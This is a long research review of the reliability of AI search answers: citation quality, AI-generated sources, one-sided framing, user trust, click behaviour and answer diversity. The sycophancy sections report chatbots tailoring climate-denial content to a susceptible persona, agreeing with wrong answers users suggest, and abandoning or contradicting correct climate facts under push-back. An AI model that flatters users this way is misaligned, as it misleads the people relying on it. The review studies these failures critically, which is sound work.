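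Agnoli and colleagues found some indirect evidence that this happens in AI Overviews. They used a language model to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. An overview's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its sources supported it (correlation 0.01). Overviews with no citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39%. If the answers depended heavily on good sources, the difference would probably be larger.

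The cited pages may also have been out of date, or the model may have learned the same material in training, so that reading the pages added little. Agnoli and colleagues point out that separating these possibilities would require comparing Gemini's health advice with and without retrieval. Outsiders can't do this from the links alone. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a chatbot appears to visit from those it cites. The displayed list is therefore an incomplete record of the search.

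### Weak pages that do support the claim

Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, a Google search for the winner could return an AI Overview that named Paul. The overview cited several sources, but the only one that said Paul had won was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Few readers would have discovered this, since people click on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

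The example comes from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared the sources of AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ordinary Google results for 11,500 queries. Overlap was measured by dividing the number of pages that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. AI Overviews and ordinary results had an average overlap of 0.18, which is roughly the score of two nine-page lists that share about three pages. Chance variation explains only part of the difference, because two overviews for the same query had an average overlap of 0.66.

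The AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to use popular websites or websites run by governments and educational institutions. The top result in ordinary search came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 53% of queries, compared with 40% for the top source in AI Overviews and 33% for Gemini's top source.

Less popular pages are not necessarily less reliable. AI Overviews use different sources from ordinary search, but the studies do not show that these sources are consistently worse. Xu and colleagues rated credibility from 0 to 1 and gave the overviews' sources an average of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. However, the first three ordinary links, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that the health pages cited in overviews did slightly worse than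 the top five ordinary results on four of six quality criteria.

Some of the cited pages are AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could read 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages, and the AI-text detector Pangram flagged about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

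The researchers first tested Pangram on 200 texts that people wrote before 2022 and 200 that recent models generated. It classified all 400 correctly. They then tested it on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated news. Pangram missed 31% of these, assuming all 105 were AI-generated, which nobody could confirm.

These tests make it possible to estimate how far off the 16% might be. If the detector flags a share q of pages, wrongly flags a share f of human pages and catches a share s of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is

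p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If Pangram wrongly flags no human texts and misses 31% of AI pages, the true share is 0.16/0.69, or about 23%. A detector that wrongly flags up to 1.5% of human texts could still make no mistakes on a sample of 200. With that error rate and no missed AI pages, the true share would be about 15%, so false alarms on this scale would change the result very little.

The larger uncertainty is whether the test texts resemble the cited pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample of human writing contained abstracts, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and news, all from before ChatGPT, so it could not show how Pangram treats a page that a person wrote last year and then polished with AI. Some flagged pages came from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where this kind of editing seems likely. Pangram also doesn't measure accuracy, and a page written with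 AI may be correct.

AI search may favour such pages, though. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI Overviews on subjects such as health and money. The overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written pages at the same position in the search results. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not in the retrieved results. When one AI system cites another's text, a reader may mistake it for an independent source even if both systems learned the statement from the same material.

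### What a correct citation leaves out

An answer can have perfect citation recall and precision and still mislead by omission. If it makes five true statements in favour of a policy and links each statement to a page that supports it, both scores are 100%, even if the answer leaves out all the evidence against the policy.

Venkit and colleagues checked for one-sided answers to 168 questions on debated subjects, meaning answers that did not include statements both for and against. More than half of each deep research system's answers were one-sided, including those from GPT-5, which had the best citations. Many of the questions were worded in favor of one side, such as one asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. When the researchers asked GPT-5's deep research agent about the same debate from opposite sides, it agreed with whichever side the question favored.

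AI Overviews sometimes take a side even when the question is more neutral. Grossman and colleagues found that 33% of overviews on debate questions, such as whether armies should use robots, effectively opened with a yes or no. Gemini did this in 6% of its answers. Some of the overviews then presented both sides.

Links to sources don't show readers what an answer leaves out, and in medicine a missing fact, such as a symptom, can matter as much as a false one. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost. The overviews earned 22% of the points for completeness, partly because the physicians had written the criteria for chatbot answers, which were longer.

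A citation also doesn't show that the source is right. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet (a short extract from a single web page), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. A parent who saw such a disagreement would still need to find out which source was more reliable.

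## Why do answers seem accurate and personal, and do users check them?

People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually don't know enough to judge the answer. They have to rely on cues such as how fluent, detailed and confident it is, whether it has links, and how well it fits their question. These cues help only if right answers have more of them than wrong ones.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

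When the models wrote explanations in their usual style, these estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59–0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' token probabilities, which the participants could not see, scored 0.75–0.78. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50–55% right. On easier questions, the same level of trust would have been more accurate.

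### Length, confident wording and links

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their replies with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the replies. The briefest replies contained only one of these phrases and the answer. GPT-3.5's short explanations had a median of 34 words and its long ones 115.

People trusted the hedged answers less, as they should. But they also trusted longer answers more, and the extra text did not help them spot mistakes. The AUROC for spotting mistakes was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reader who asks for more detail to judge an answer may therefore just become more convinced by it. In the exam experiments, the model chose its answer first and explained it afterwards, so it justified its wrong answers too.

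The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. There, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own exam answers did not improve because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Accurate statements of uncertainty are therefore most useful to people who can check another source, but chatbots seldom provide them unprompted.

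The evidence on links is less direct. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 study, raters found YouChat the most helpful of four AI search engines, although its citations were the worst. Readers may find a link reassuring even if they never open it, because it makes the statement look checkable.

The layout may add to this impression. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* quotes researchers who analysed four chatbots' answers about environmental problems. They argue that a concise reply in a single text box, often in an authoritative tone, gives chatbots "an air of wisdom", but they did not test this on readers.

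### Adapting the wording and adapting the facts

A chatbot also replies to the user's exact question, which makes the answer feel personal. It can adapt the answer's form (its tone, level and examples) or its substance (the claims it makes).

Suppose a 12-year-old and a physics teacher both ask whether carbon dioxide is the main cause of recent global warming. The child might read that the gas acts like a blanket around the Earth, while the teacher might read that it absorbs infrared radiation and sends part of it back down. Both answers are yes, for the same reason, but they share few words. Each user could feel that the answer was written for them, even though both learn the same facts.

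Suppose the teacher adds, "I don't trust climate scientists." A chatbot could still adapt only the form, for example by starting with temperature records instead of the scientific consensus. If it replied that natural cycles probably explain most of the warming, it would be changing the substance and giving the teacher a false answer because of a remark about scientists.

In *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), the campaign group Global Witness reports changes of this second kind. It put climate questions to chatbots as two invented users, one of whom held beliefs that might make them receptive to disinformation. Grok gave climate-denial content to the user who appeared to be anti-science, according to The Nerve's *A solid line-up of truth-tellers* (2025). Radio Free (2025) reports that ChatGPT also shared misleading claims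 but added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics or deniers, and that Meta AI's recommendations were similar for both users. Meta AI's result suggests that developers can prevent such a shift. The test does not show how often these shifts happen in ordinary conversations.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) divides it into agreeing with false claims, endorsing the user's reasoning and mirroring the user's emotions. Agreeing with false claims is the easiest to measure, because researchers can add a user's opinion to questions with known answers.

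An early study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024), gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. The newest of these chatbots date from 2023. The study also could not separate sycophancy from a model's own leanings, since a chatbot that agrees with one user that climate change is a serious threat might say the same to everybody.

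Later tests used factual questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues in which the user suggested a wrong answer with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 64% of the time on average, with rates from 47% to 95%.

### What happens when a user disagrees

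Users can also object to correct answers. UNESCO and University College London (UCL) tested how models respond for a report on climate information, which they presented at the UN climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting fabricated evidence, and all 15 models abandoned correct answers.

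Das (2026) found in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and that about 80% of the models' concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. If concessions caused the whole fall in accuracy, the first objection accounted for about 25 to 28 points of it, which means that an expression of doubt with no evidence behind it overturned roughly a quarter of the answers.

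Accounts of the report differ on how many models endorsed false climate claims. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model eventually confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to Global Issues, only some models did so. The difference matters because endorsing a false claim misinforms users, whereas withdrawing a correct answer leaves them uncertain.

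The models had the knowledge. The best ones answered 88–96% of textbook-style questions correctly when nobody objected, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. They scored lower, at 71–77%, when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Average accuracy also varied with the user's language, from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili.

A model should sometimes take an objection seriously, because users are sometimes right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being correct, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, users would object to 18 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so an objection raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%. The model should then express less confidence but keep its answer. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Atwell and colleagues, who found that models move further towards the user's view than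 this kind of calculation justifies.

They also cite a milder result from Fanous and colleagues, who found that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed with them on medical or mathematical questions. The subjects and models differ from those in the UNESCO and UCL report, so the two figures do not show whether sycophancy is getting better or worse.

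Preference training probably contributes, because raters tend to reward agreement, and users seem to do the same. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, which Batista and Griffiths summarise, people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues found that people also considered sycophantic models less biased. A close fit with the user's view can therefore make an answer seem more trustworthy while making it less accurate.

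### How true examples can strengthen a false belief

A chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths showed this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

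| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, in the last row, had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, so they knew their guess was doubtful. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery.

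Confirming examples are persuasive because they would be strong evidence if the chatbot had picked them at random from the sequences allowed by the rule. If a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two", for instance, the chatbot might offer 8-10-12. With numbers from 2 to 100, only 48 sequences fit that guess, while 125,000 fit the true rule, so a random pick would be about 2,600 times as likely to be 8-10-12 under the participant's guess as under the true rule. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because the participant had guessed that rule, and it would have done so whichever rule was true, so the example is no evidence for the guess.

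Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this for users who reason correctly but assume that the examples are unbiased:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible rule, d₀ is the first sequence and d₁ is an example that the chatbot chose to fit the user's guess. The proof assumes that the share of users who guess each rule equals that rule's probability given d₀. The chatbot's examples then appear as often as users expect, so the average belief in each rule (the left-hand side) does not change during the chat. But individual users become surer of their own first guess as the examples accumulate.

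Every sequence in the experiment fitted the true rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors. The task was abstract, though, and took the typical participant about five minutes. It is unclear whether the effect would be as large for a political belief or a medical worry, where people start with stronger views and may consult other sources. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

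### How often people look at the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, they clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. They also clicked ordinary results less often than on pages without an overview (8% of visits against 15%) and ended their browsing session more often (26% against 16%).

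Summaries appear more often for certain kinds of search, and those searches might lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew team found that the difference in clicks remained after they controlled for the length and grammar of the query and for individual habits. The researchers could match clicks only to the first three sources in each summary, so they may have missed a few clicks on later sources. On a phone, the summary may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

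A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. In early 2026, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen paid 1,065 American adults to install a browser extension for two weeks, without telling them what it was for. The extension removed Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and left the page unchanged for another. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), a critical commentary on Google, reports that on searches that triggered an overview, showing the overview cut clicks to outside websites from 0.62 to 0.37 per search and raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 73%.

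Only about 7% of the remaining clicks, or roughly one for every 40 searches, went to sources cited in the overview. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports no measurable difference in time on site or in how often people returned to the search, although Google has argued that AI search sends websites fewer but better visits. If overviews had left mainly readers who wanted to check something carefully, those readers might have stayed longer on the pages they opened.

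*AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) reports data from the market-research company GWI showing that 50% of daily AI Overview users click on sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. These figures and the low rates above can both be true, because GWI's figures are shares of people rather than shares of visits. Someone who sees five overviews a day and clicks a source 1% of the time has a 78% chance of clicking at least once in a month, and could then truthfully say that they click on sources. Frequent users have more chances to do so.

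Not clicking is also often reasonable. If one answer in ten is wrong and a check takes two minutes, checking saves time only when a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes. Few people need to confirm a film's running time, but a drug dose is worth checking. Users can usually tell how serious a mistake would be, even when they can't tell how likely it is. The click data mix trivial searches with important ones, so people may be checking the few answers that matter to them, although neither study measured this. Both studies cover search summaries, and people may treat chatbot answers differently.

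Users do apply some judgment to AI answers. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers, and they responded sensibly when an answer expressed uncertainty. In the Reuters Institute's survey, far more people cited speed and ease than reliability as a reason for using AI, so many may already regard its answers as provisional.

Seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or see whether it is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). But in an August 2026 survey, 59% of American adults said they saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Someone who looks up a chatbot's claim on Google may therefore be comparing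 one AI answer with another.

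## How similar are answers across users and models?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer might ask again, try another company's chatbot or read several answers on the same subject. How much this helps depends on three kinds of similarity. A model may give nearly the same answer each time it is asked. Different models may give similar answers. And a model's answers on a subject may contain only a narrow range of claims, however people word their requests.

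A model can answer a question in much the same way each time, yet differently from other models. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten models to prove nine mathematical results, ten times each. For Fermat's little theorem, Google's Gemini models consistently used induction, while OpenAI's GPT models tended to use Euler's theorem.

### Comparing texts and counting claims

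The quickest way to compare answers is with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which acts as a direction in space, and texts about similar things get similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine similarity of their directions, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Unrelated texts score close to 0. Researchers usually average the score over all pairs in a set, so a set of 50 answers has 1,225 pairs to average.

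Embeddings capture subject and style better than exact meaning. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, give the example of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added, which have a similarity of 0.94. They count distinct claims instead, with a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species. If claim i makes up a share p_i of all the claims in a set of answers, the Hill-Shannon diversity is

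D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

The quantity in brackets is the entropy of the shares. Suppose a set of answers about a war contains four different claims about its cause. If each makes up 25%, the entropy is ln 4 and D is 4. If the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.59 and D is about 1.8. Readers will mostly see one of the four claims, so the set is slightly less varied than one with two equally common claims. A set with a score of 2,000 is twice as diverse as one with a score of 1,000.

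### Answers to open-ended requests

The best-known evidence that chatbots sound alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026). Its dataset contains 26,070 requests that have no single right answer, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. More than half asked for creative writing, and about a quarter for an explanation of a concept. The researchers put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 of them.

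Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79% of cases the average similarity among those answers was above 0.8. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another model seems to bring only slightly more variety than asking the same one again. Some answers matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

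Users phrase the same request in different ways, but Jiang and colleagues found that rephrasing made answers only slightly more varied. They wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 requests. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings of the same request.

Making the sampling more random did not reduce the similarity much either. The main tests used a temperature of 1 and drew each token from the most likely candidates that together held 90% of the probability. The researchers also tried a temperature of 2 with "min-p" sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top candidate. Near-identical answers became less common, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and 81% were above 0.7.

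A score of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues compare it with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a subject and a format. Using answers from 43 of the original models, the researchers measured how similar answers to the same request are when their ideas differ. In the table, the first two rows are medians and the others are averages.

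| Answers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 |
| To the same request, from different models | 0.71–0.82 |
| To the same request, from the same model | 0.82 |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.82 therefore comes from answering the same request. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues report 61% for all pairs. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues say in their revised version that the 0.1–0.2 range only illustrates the scale and is not a matched baseline.

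The two teams also disagree about the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models. Of the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85% used a river. The Hill-Shannon diversity was 1.86, about the same as in the example with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. In the 43 original models' answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% used weaving.

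The answers were concentrated, but they did not form two groups. Time was an unusually favourable example because its answers were among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The problem persists in newer models. Across all 12 subjects, the average similarity within a model was still 0.805.

Neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The studies therefore show that models repeat themselves on open-ended requests, but not that they do so more than people would. Human writers might also overuse the river as a metaphor for time, since it is among the oldest.

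Jiang and colleagues used human raters to study which answers people prefer. They chose 50 of the requests and, for each one, collected 25 ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 judgements on each of ten pairs of answers, making 31,250 in all. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from language models and from the reward models that developers use in preference training. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the raters. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers much higher than the others, training with it could lead a chatbot to give only that one.

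Part of this drop is probably a statistical effect. When people rate a group of answers almost equally, there is little real difference to predict, so even a good automated rater would show a weaker correlation.

### The range of claims on a topic

Wright and colleagues instead studied how many distinct claims people would come across if they asked about a topic in many ways. In the 2026 version of their study, they tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and 2025. The 155 topics included 30 general ones, such as free speech and nuclear weapons, and 125 people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, they used 200 request templates that people had written, such as one asking for an essay. Each model answered every request both with and without retrieval, which produced 1.7 million answers.

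A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then split the answers into 70 million single claims, working through three sentences at a time. To find claims that meant the same thing, the researchers used a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two claims went into the same group only if each followed from the other. For example, "Shannon founded information theory" and "Information theory was founded by Shannon" would be grouped together. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so the program checked each claim against only the six most similar earlier ones.

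An automated check rated the groups 4.17 out of 5 for holding claims with the same meaning, but it also found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims examined belonged in a group. Counting these as separate claims makes every diversity score somewhat too high.

A fair comparison also has to allow for claims that the sample missed. Suppose one model has a small stock of claims and another a large one, and researchers collect 1,000 claims from each. The sample may contain nearly everything the first model has to offer but only the commonest claims of the second, so the gap between them will look too small. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was, using

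V = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of distinct claims that appear once, and f₂ is the number that appear twice. The coverage, V, is the estimated chance that the model's next claim is already in the sample. With 1,000 claims, of which 200 appear once and 100 appear twice, V is about 80%. This is Turing's method for estimating how often something new will come up, with a small correction. For each topic, the researchers randomly removed claims from the samples with higher coverage until all the models had the same coverage, before calculating diversity.

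Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen. The biggest increases were in Gemma 3 and GPT-5, whose answers had more than five times GPT-4o's effective number of claims. GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, about 19% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results often had lower coverage than the models' answers and the researchers did not reduce the models' samples to match.

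That comparison is about what a whole population could come across. Few people read 40 web pages about the Berlin Wall, and someone who opens only the first search result may see fewer claims than someone who reads a long chatbot answer. The difference matters when thousands of people look up the same topic, because those who use search can end up on different pages.

Retrieval made answers more varied, adding about 660 points to a model's diversity score from a base of about 940. Larger models gave less varied answers. Small models scored about 220 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so return to the same material, which is one of several possible causes of convergence.

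Another possible explanation is that smaller models make more mistakes. The diversity score counts every distinct claim, true or false, so a model that invented a different birthplace for Napoleon in each answer would score higher than one that always gave the correct one. Wright and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they acknowledge that diversity has to be considered alongside it. Errors could therefore explain some of the small models' advantage, and perhaps some of the differences between other models.

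### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Jiang and colleagues describe models that keep repeating themselves, while Wright and colleagues describe models that have become much more varied. Both can be right, because the studies used different kinds of requests. In Jiang's study, models answered the same request 50 times, and many of the requests were for something short and creative. In Wright's, they answered 200 different requests about a topic, mostly for informative text. A model could compare time to a river in nine answers out of ten and still mention different facts in each of its essays about Napoleon.

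The measures also respond to different things, so the same answers can look almost unchanged by one measure and several times more diverse by the other. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding method to their own 1.7 million answers, with a different embedding model, most of the improvement over time disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size. Search results still looked more varied than the models' answers, and GPT-5's average similarity was still 0.2 lower than GPT-4o's.

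For example, two essays about the Berlin Wall might both open with the Cold War, describe the building of the Wall and end with its fall. One mentions the number of watchtowers and the other a famous escape. Their embeddings will be very similar because the essays share a subject, structure and tone. A few new details hardly change an embedding's direction, but each one adds a full claim to a count of claims.

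Embedding similarity can therefore miss factual differences, including contradictions, while counting claims can miss similarity in emphasis. If every essay presented the fall of the Berlin Wall as a triumph of one American president, but each added different minor details, the set would score well for diversity even though all its readers got the same interpretation. Counting claims also gives a trivial detail the same weight as a major cause and ignores partial overlap between claims.

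Neither study establishes how much different models' claims overlap. Jiang and colleagues compared models using embeddings, and Wright and colleagues calculated a separate score for each model. Two models could both score 2,600 while making almost the same claims or almost entirely different ones. This overlap matters to someone who asks a second chatbot hoping to learn something new.

### Countries and languages

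Retrieval increased diversity much more for some countries than for others. Without it, topics from most of the 12 countries had similar diversity scores, though those from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored somewhat higher. The largest gains from retrieval were for general topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Retrieval added more diversity where search results on a country's topics were more varied (correlation 0.73). Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, so they may have found fewer pages about some of the other countries.

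They also compared the models' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, to see whose account the models reproduce. They calculated the diversity of the claims that matched each set of articles. The claims matching the English articles were clearly more diverse for five of the eight countries, and those matching the local-language articles were clearly more diverse for none. The models also reproduced more of Wikipedia's content on American topics than on those of any other country.

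All the requests were in English, so these results apply to people who ask in English. Some of the gap may also come from article length, since a longer English article contains more claims to match. But the pattern fits the news test in which chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. Someone who asks about an event in Ethiopian or Korean history may get a correct, detailed answer that contains little of what local writers consider important.

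### Questions with several valid answers

Embeddings and claim counts both compare answers with one another. Kirsten and colleagues instead measure what share of the valid answers to a question a model produces. False answers and rewordings of the same answer don't increase this share. The method requires a list of valid answers, which is feasible to compile for a question about Nobel Prize winners but not for one about why people lie.

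Questions with more than one valid answer are common. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to classify 500 short questions from WildChat, and it put about 75% in this category.

The researchers asked ten models about well-known people in six professions, including physicists, poets and women philosophers, to see how many of the valid answers the models would give. They used six kinds of request for each profession, such as a short article or a poem, and repeated each one 100 times. In ten answers to the same request, the models named only 1.9 to 4 different people on average. When asked for a short article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times. Raising Gemini 3's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 changed the wording much more than the choice of person.

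Together, the ten models named between 2% and 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists for these professions. Those percentages make the models look narrower than they are, because the lists include many obscure people. Most of the 4,983 names on the list of composers would be strange answers to a request for a well-known composer. The small number of names in ten answers is better evidence of narrowness, since a typical reader could easily think of more than four well-known composers.

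The models could usually produce many more names than they gave by default. Kirsten and colleagues call the range of default answers a model's accessible diversity, and the range it gives under persistent questioning its latent diversity. To measure latent diversity, they started a new conversation for each request and told the model to avoid everyone it had already named. Gemini 3 had the lowest accessible diversity, at 1.9 names in ten answers, but it produced an average of 88 valid names over 100 rounds of this questioning. Some other models soon ran out of valid names. Qwen 2.5 averaged only 26, and 71% of the names it gave were invalid. For example, it listed Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

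Ordinary follow-up questions also produced more varied answers. When the researchers asked "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in the same conversation, the models gave an average of 8.2 different valid names, compared with 2.9 from ten separate conversations. The variety users see therefore depends partly on how they use the chatbot, and those who ask only once see the least.

More variety within each model's answers did not always mean more variety between models. The table shows the total number of valid names from all the models and how many different people those names referred to, based on ten answers to each request.

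| How the researchers asked | Sum of the ten models' totals | Different people overall |
|---|---|---|
| Same request in separate conversations | 538 | 227 |
| New conversations, excluding earlier names | 1,301 | 275 |
| Follow-up questions in one conversation | 1,362 | 511 |

Excluding earlier names more than doubled the first total but added only 48 people overall. Once the most famous people were excluded, the models mostly named the same next most famous ones. Follow-up questions led different models to name different people.

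For mathematical proofs, the default answers were just as narrow. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but in ten attempts, models kept giving Euclid's. That is a sensible choice for a student who wants one proof, but less useful to a class whose members all ask the same chatbot and compare answers, or to someone who did not understand Euclid's argument and needs a different one.

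### AI agents and human analysts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI agents with people on one research task. In an earlier project, 73 teams of social scientists had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams chose different countries, years and statistical methods, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two AI agents that write and run their own code, each did the whole study 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

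The researchers compared these attempts with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random. They recorded which of 174 possible choices each statistical analysis included, then calculated the overlap between two analyses as the number of choices they shared divided by the number that appeared in either.

| | Analyses run | Median overlap within the group | Estimates consistent with no effect | Concluded that immigration reduces support |
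|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | about 0.45 | 59% | 8 of 72 (original project) |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | about 0.45 | 77% | 2 of 20 |
| Codex | 359 | 0.70 | 61% | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code ran three times as many analyses as the human teams, and its analyses were about as varied as theirs. Codex matched the human teams only in the number of analyses. Its choices were much more alike than theirs, although Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that it matched the teams' diversity. Both agents also used a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 attempts and one of Codex's.

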